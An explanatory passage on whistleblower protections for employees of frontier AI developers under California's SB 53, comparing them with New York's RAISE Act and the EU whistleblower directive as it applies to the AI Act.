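Under SB 53, frontier developers may not prevent certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. These employees can report to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for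 legitimate reasons.

Large frontier developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors must be told about the reports at least every three months, except where a report accuses one of them. This would reduce the risk of a board missing years of warnings, as Blue Bell's did.

The protection is narrow in two ways. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. It also concerns extreme harm, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It wouldn't protect an employee of the hiring tool's maker who reported the tool's treatment of carers.

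New York's RAISE Act has no comparable section, so employees there must rely on the state's general law. The EU protects more people. Its whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. An organisation that receives a report through its internal channel must acknowledge it within seven days and normally give feedback within three months.

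Three months may be too long if a launch is a week away. EU whistleblowers can go straight to the authorities, and can sometimes go public if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. An employee in California can also reach the attorney general before the launch. Under SB 53, the attorney general could then seek a fine but would have no express power to delay the launch.
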